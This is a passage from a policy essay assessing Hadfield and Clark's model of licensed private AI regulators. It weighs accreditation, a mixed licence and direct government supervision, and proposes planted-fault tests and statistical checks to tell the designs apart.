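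Hadfield and Clark blame the rating and aviation failures on weak government oversight. They point out that the law shielded the rating agencies from liability for mistakes, and that government inspectors had repeatedly warned that the FAA's oversight was inadequate. Their explanation fits the 737 MAX well, because an FAA engineer who understood the software could have objected to its reliance on one sensor. It fits the ratings less well, because even a better-funded overseer would have had to recognise that the agencies' models were wrong while the results looked good.

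The three cases show that a disaster can happen despite an approved process, but not how often, because people remember these cases for their failures. Most farms with good audit scores do not poison anyone. In all three cases, the organisation being assessed also paid or employed its assessors, so we cannot separate the effect of judging by process from that of the conflict of interest. Medicare's blind re-surveys are better evidence of frequency. They found that accreditors had missed serious faults at most of the hospitals where state inspectors found them.

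### Reasons to doubt the argument

The expert group in Hadfield and Clark's bioweapons example could reject a well-documented method that does not work, which a checklist cannot do. But experts can disagree. In 2014 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them (26%). Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%. Deciding whether a regulator meets a minimum standard may be easier than choosing the best papers, but a licensing authority should test this by giving some applications to two panels.

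Another problem is that few people are qualified. Hadfield and Clark note that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation from which METR grew and later led AI safety at a US government institute. Such careers provide the knowledge a panel needs, but they also mean many experts will know the people they are judging. Expert judgement is better than box-checking if the panel can run its own tests and publishes its reasons, but a panel that only reads applications is likely to reward the best-written ones.

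Process rules can improve results. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied California workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random. Over the following years, those workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than similar workplaces that were not chosen. The inspectors were enforcing rules about conduct. Because the workplaces were chosen at random, this is stronger evidence than Bennear's study of pollution planning, which compared states that had chosen their own laws.

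Both studies concern harms that people understand fairly well and can count. They support process rules for protecting model weights or keeping complete logs, where the link between conduct and safety is clear. They offer less support for rules on how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, which an authority could impose for years without learning whether they helped.

Frequent harms can have measurable outcome targets, so the argument that licensing falls back on process applies only to some harms. An authority can judge a regulator of robotaxis by injuries per mile, so it need not rely on paperwork there. But a regulator might use a good road safety record to sell its services for preventing biological attacks. A licence should therefore state which harms it covers and what evidence supports it.

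### Accreditation, a mixed licence or direct supervision

Pure accreditation is the easiest design to administer. Officials can check documents quickly, new regulators can enter without a track record, and a decision to withdraw a licence is easy to defend in court. It suits voluntary schemes in which a certificate has few legal consequences, but it is a poor fit for catastrophic risk because the work that matters most is the easiest to cut.

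Under a mixed licence, the kind of condition applied to each harm would depend on how many times an average regulator's clients would cause it in a year. The thresholds here are illustrative.

| Expected harms per regulator per year | Example | Main licence condition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | Injuries involving robotaxis | A risk-adjusted outcome target |
| 10 to 100 | Break-ins by AI agents | An inquiry if the count is high, plus tests with planted faults |
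| Fewer than 10 | AI-assisted biological attacks | Tests with planted faults, process standards and a risk estimate from a common model |

These boundaries reflect how hard it is to recognise a bad regulator from a small number of harms. In the middle row, with 30 expected harms, a regulator whose clients are 50% more dangerous than average would exceed the upper 95% limit about three-quarters of the time. A type of harm could move up the table if more people used AI or victims became more likely to report it.

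Each condition would be a separate minimum, so a regulator could not offset a failed bioweapons test with a good road safety record. A missed outcome target would first lead to an investigation, because chance or risky clients might explain it. A regulator that failed the planted-fault test twice would lose its licence for that harm, and one that concealed incidents would lose all its licences. Courts could give more weight to a certificate based on an outcome target than to one based on process standards.

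The mixed licence has its own weaknesses. Small regulators would face tests and process standards for most harms, including those for which larger regulators could be judged on results. Staff would shift towards the harms that have targets unless the authority licensed catastrophic risk separately. The rules would also be complicated, and Hadfield and Clark warn that complexity makes a regulatory system easier to exploit.

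Under direct supervision, government examiners would inspect frontier developers, much as the NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. Developers could not choose a lenient examiner. Private regulators save a government a lot of work when it can oversee ten of them instead of a thousand companies, but little when it would oversee three instead of six frontier developers, especially if officials must still check the regulators' tests.

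Direct government supervision would not make catastrophes easier to count. Wilson described government agencies falling back on procedure, so public examiners could become box-checkers too. Unlike a private regulator, though, an examiner on a public salary gains nothing by keeping a developer's business. Governments can still be lenient for political reasons, and Hadfield and Clark say their own model cannot fix a lack of will to regulate.

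They also doubt that public employees would invent new ways of testing AI, because governments struggle to hire top engineers and are not built to take the necessary risks. The UK's AI Security Institute, which runs its own tests on frontier models, is some evidence against the strongest version of that claim. A government could also hire private red-teaming companies and assign them to developers, so that developers do not choose their own testers. But a country with no frontier developers on its territory would find direct supervision difficult, and a licence that several governments recognise may be more practical for it.

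### Evidence that would separate the designs

Once some regulators are operating, an authority could check whether process scores predict harm. It would score the documented safeguards of each robotaxi or hiring-software company, then compare those scores with the companies' risk-adjusted harm rates a year later. With 200 companies, a correlation stronger than about 0.14 in either direction would be unlikely to arise by chance, but with only ten regulators it would have to exceed 0.63. If higher scores went with clearly lower harm, accreditation would be a reasonable and cheaper substitute for outcome targets on those harms. Otherwise, officials would have little reason to trust similar scores for catastrophic risk.

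Comparing regulators' fees with the share of planted faults they find would show whether competition was lowering quality. If the cheapest regulators found as many faults as the others, competition would be producing the efficiency that Hadfield and Clark expect. If they found fewer and were gaining clients, the licence would not be keeping quality constant. The authority could also record which clients change regulators. Suppose 30 of 100 developers left their regulator within a year of an unfavourable report, compared with 10 of 100 after a favourable one. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, and the authority should then consider assigning regulators itself.

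To compare private regulators with direct supervision, government and private teams could examine copies of the same models with the same planted faults. Distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 60% would take about 80 faults per team. If the private teams clearly found more faults, that would be a reason to keep private testers, though the government could still assign and pay them. If the government teams did as well, there would be little reason to let frontier developers choose their own overseers.

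The authority's decisions are also evidence of whether licensing has fallen back on process. The authority could publish its reason for every refusal, suspension and revocation, along with each regulator's test results. If, after five years, it had acted only on missing documents while some regulators were finding half as many planted faults as others, the scheme would be accreditation in practice.
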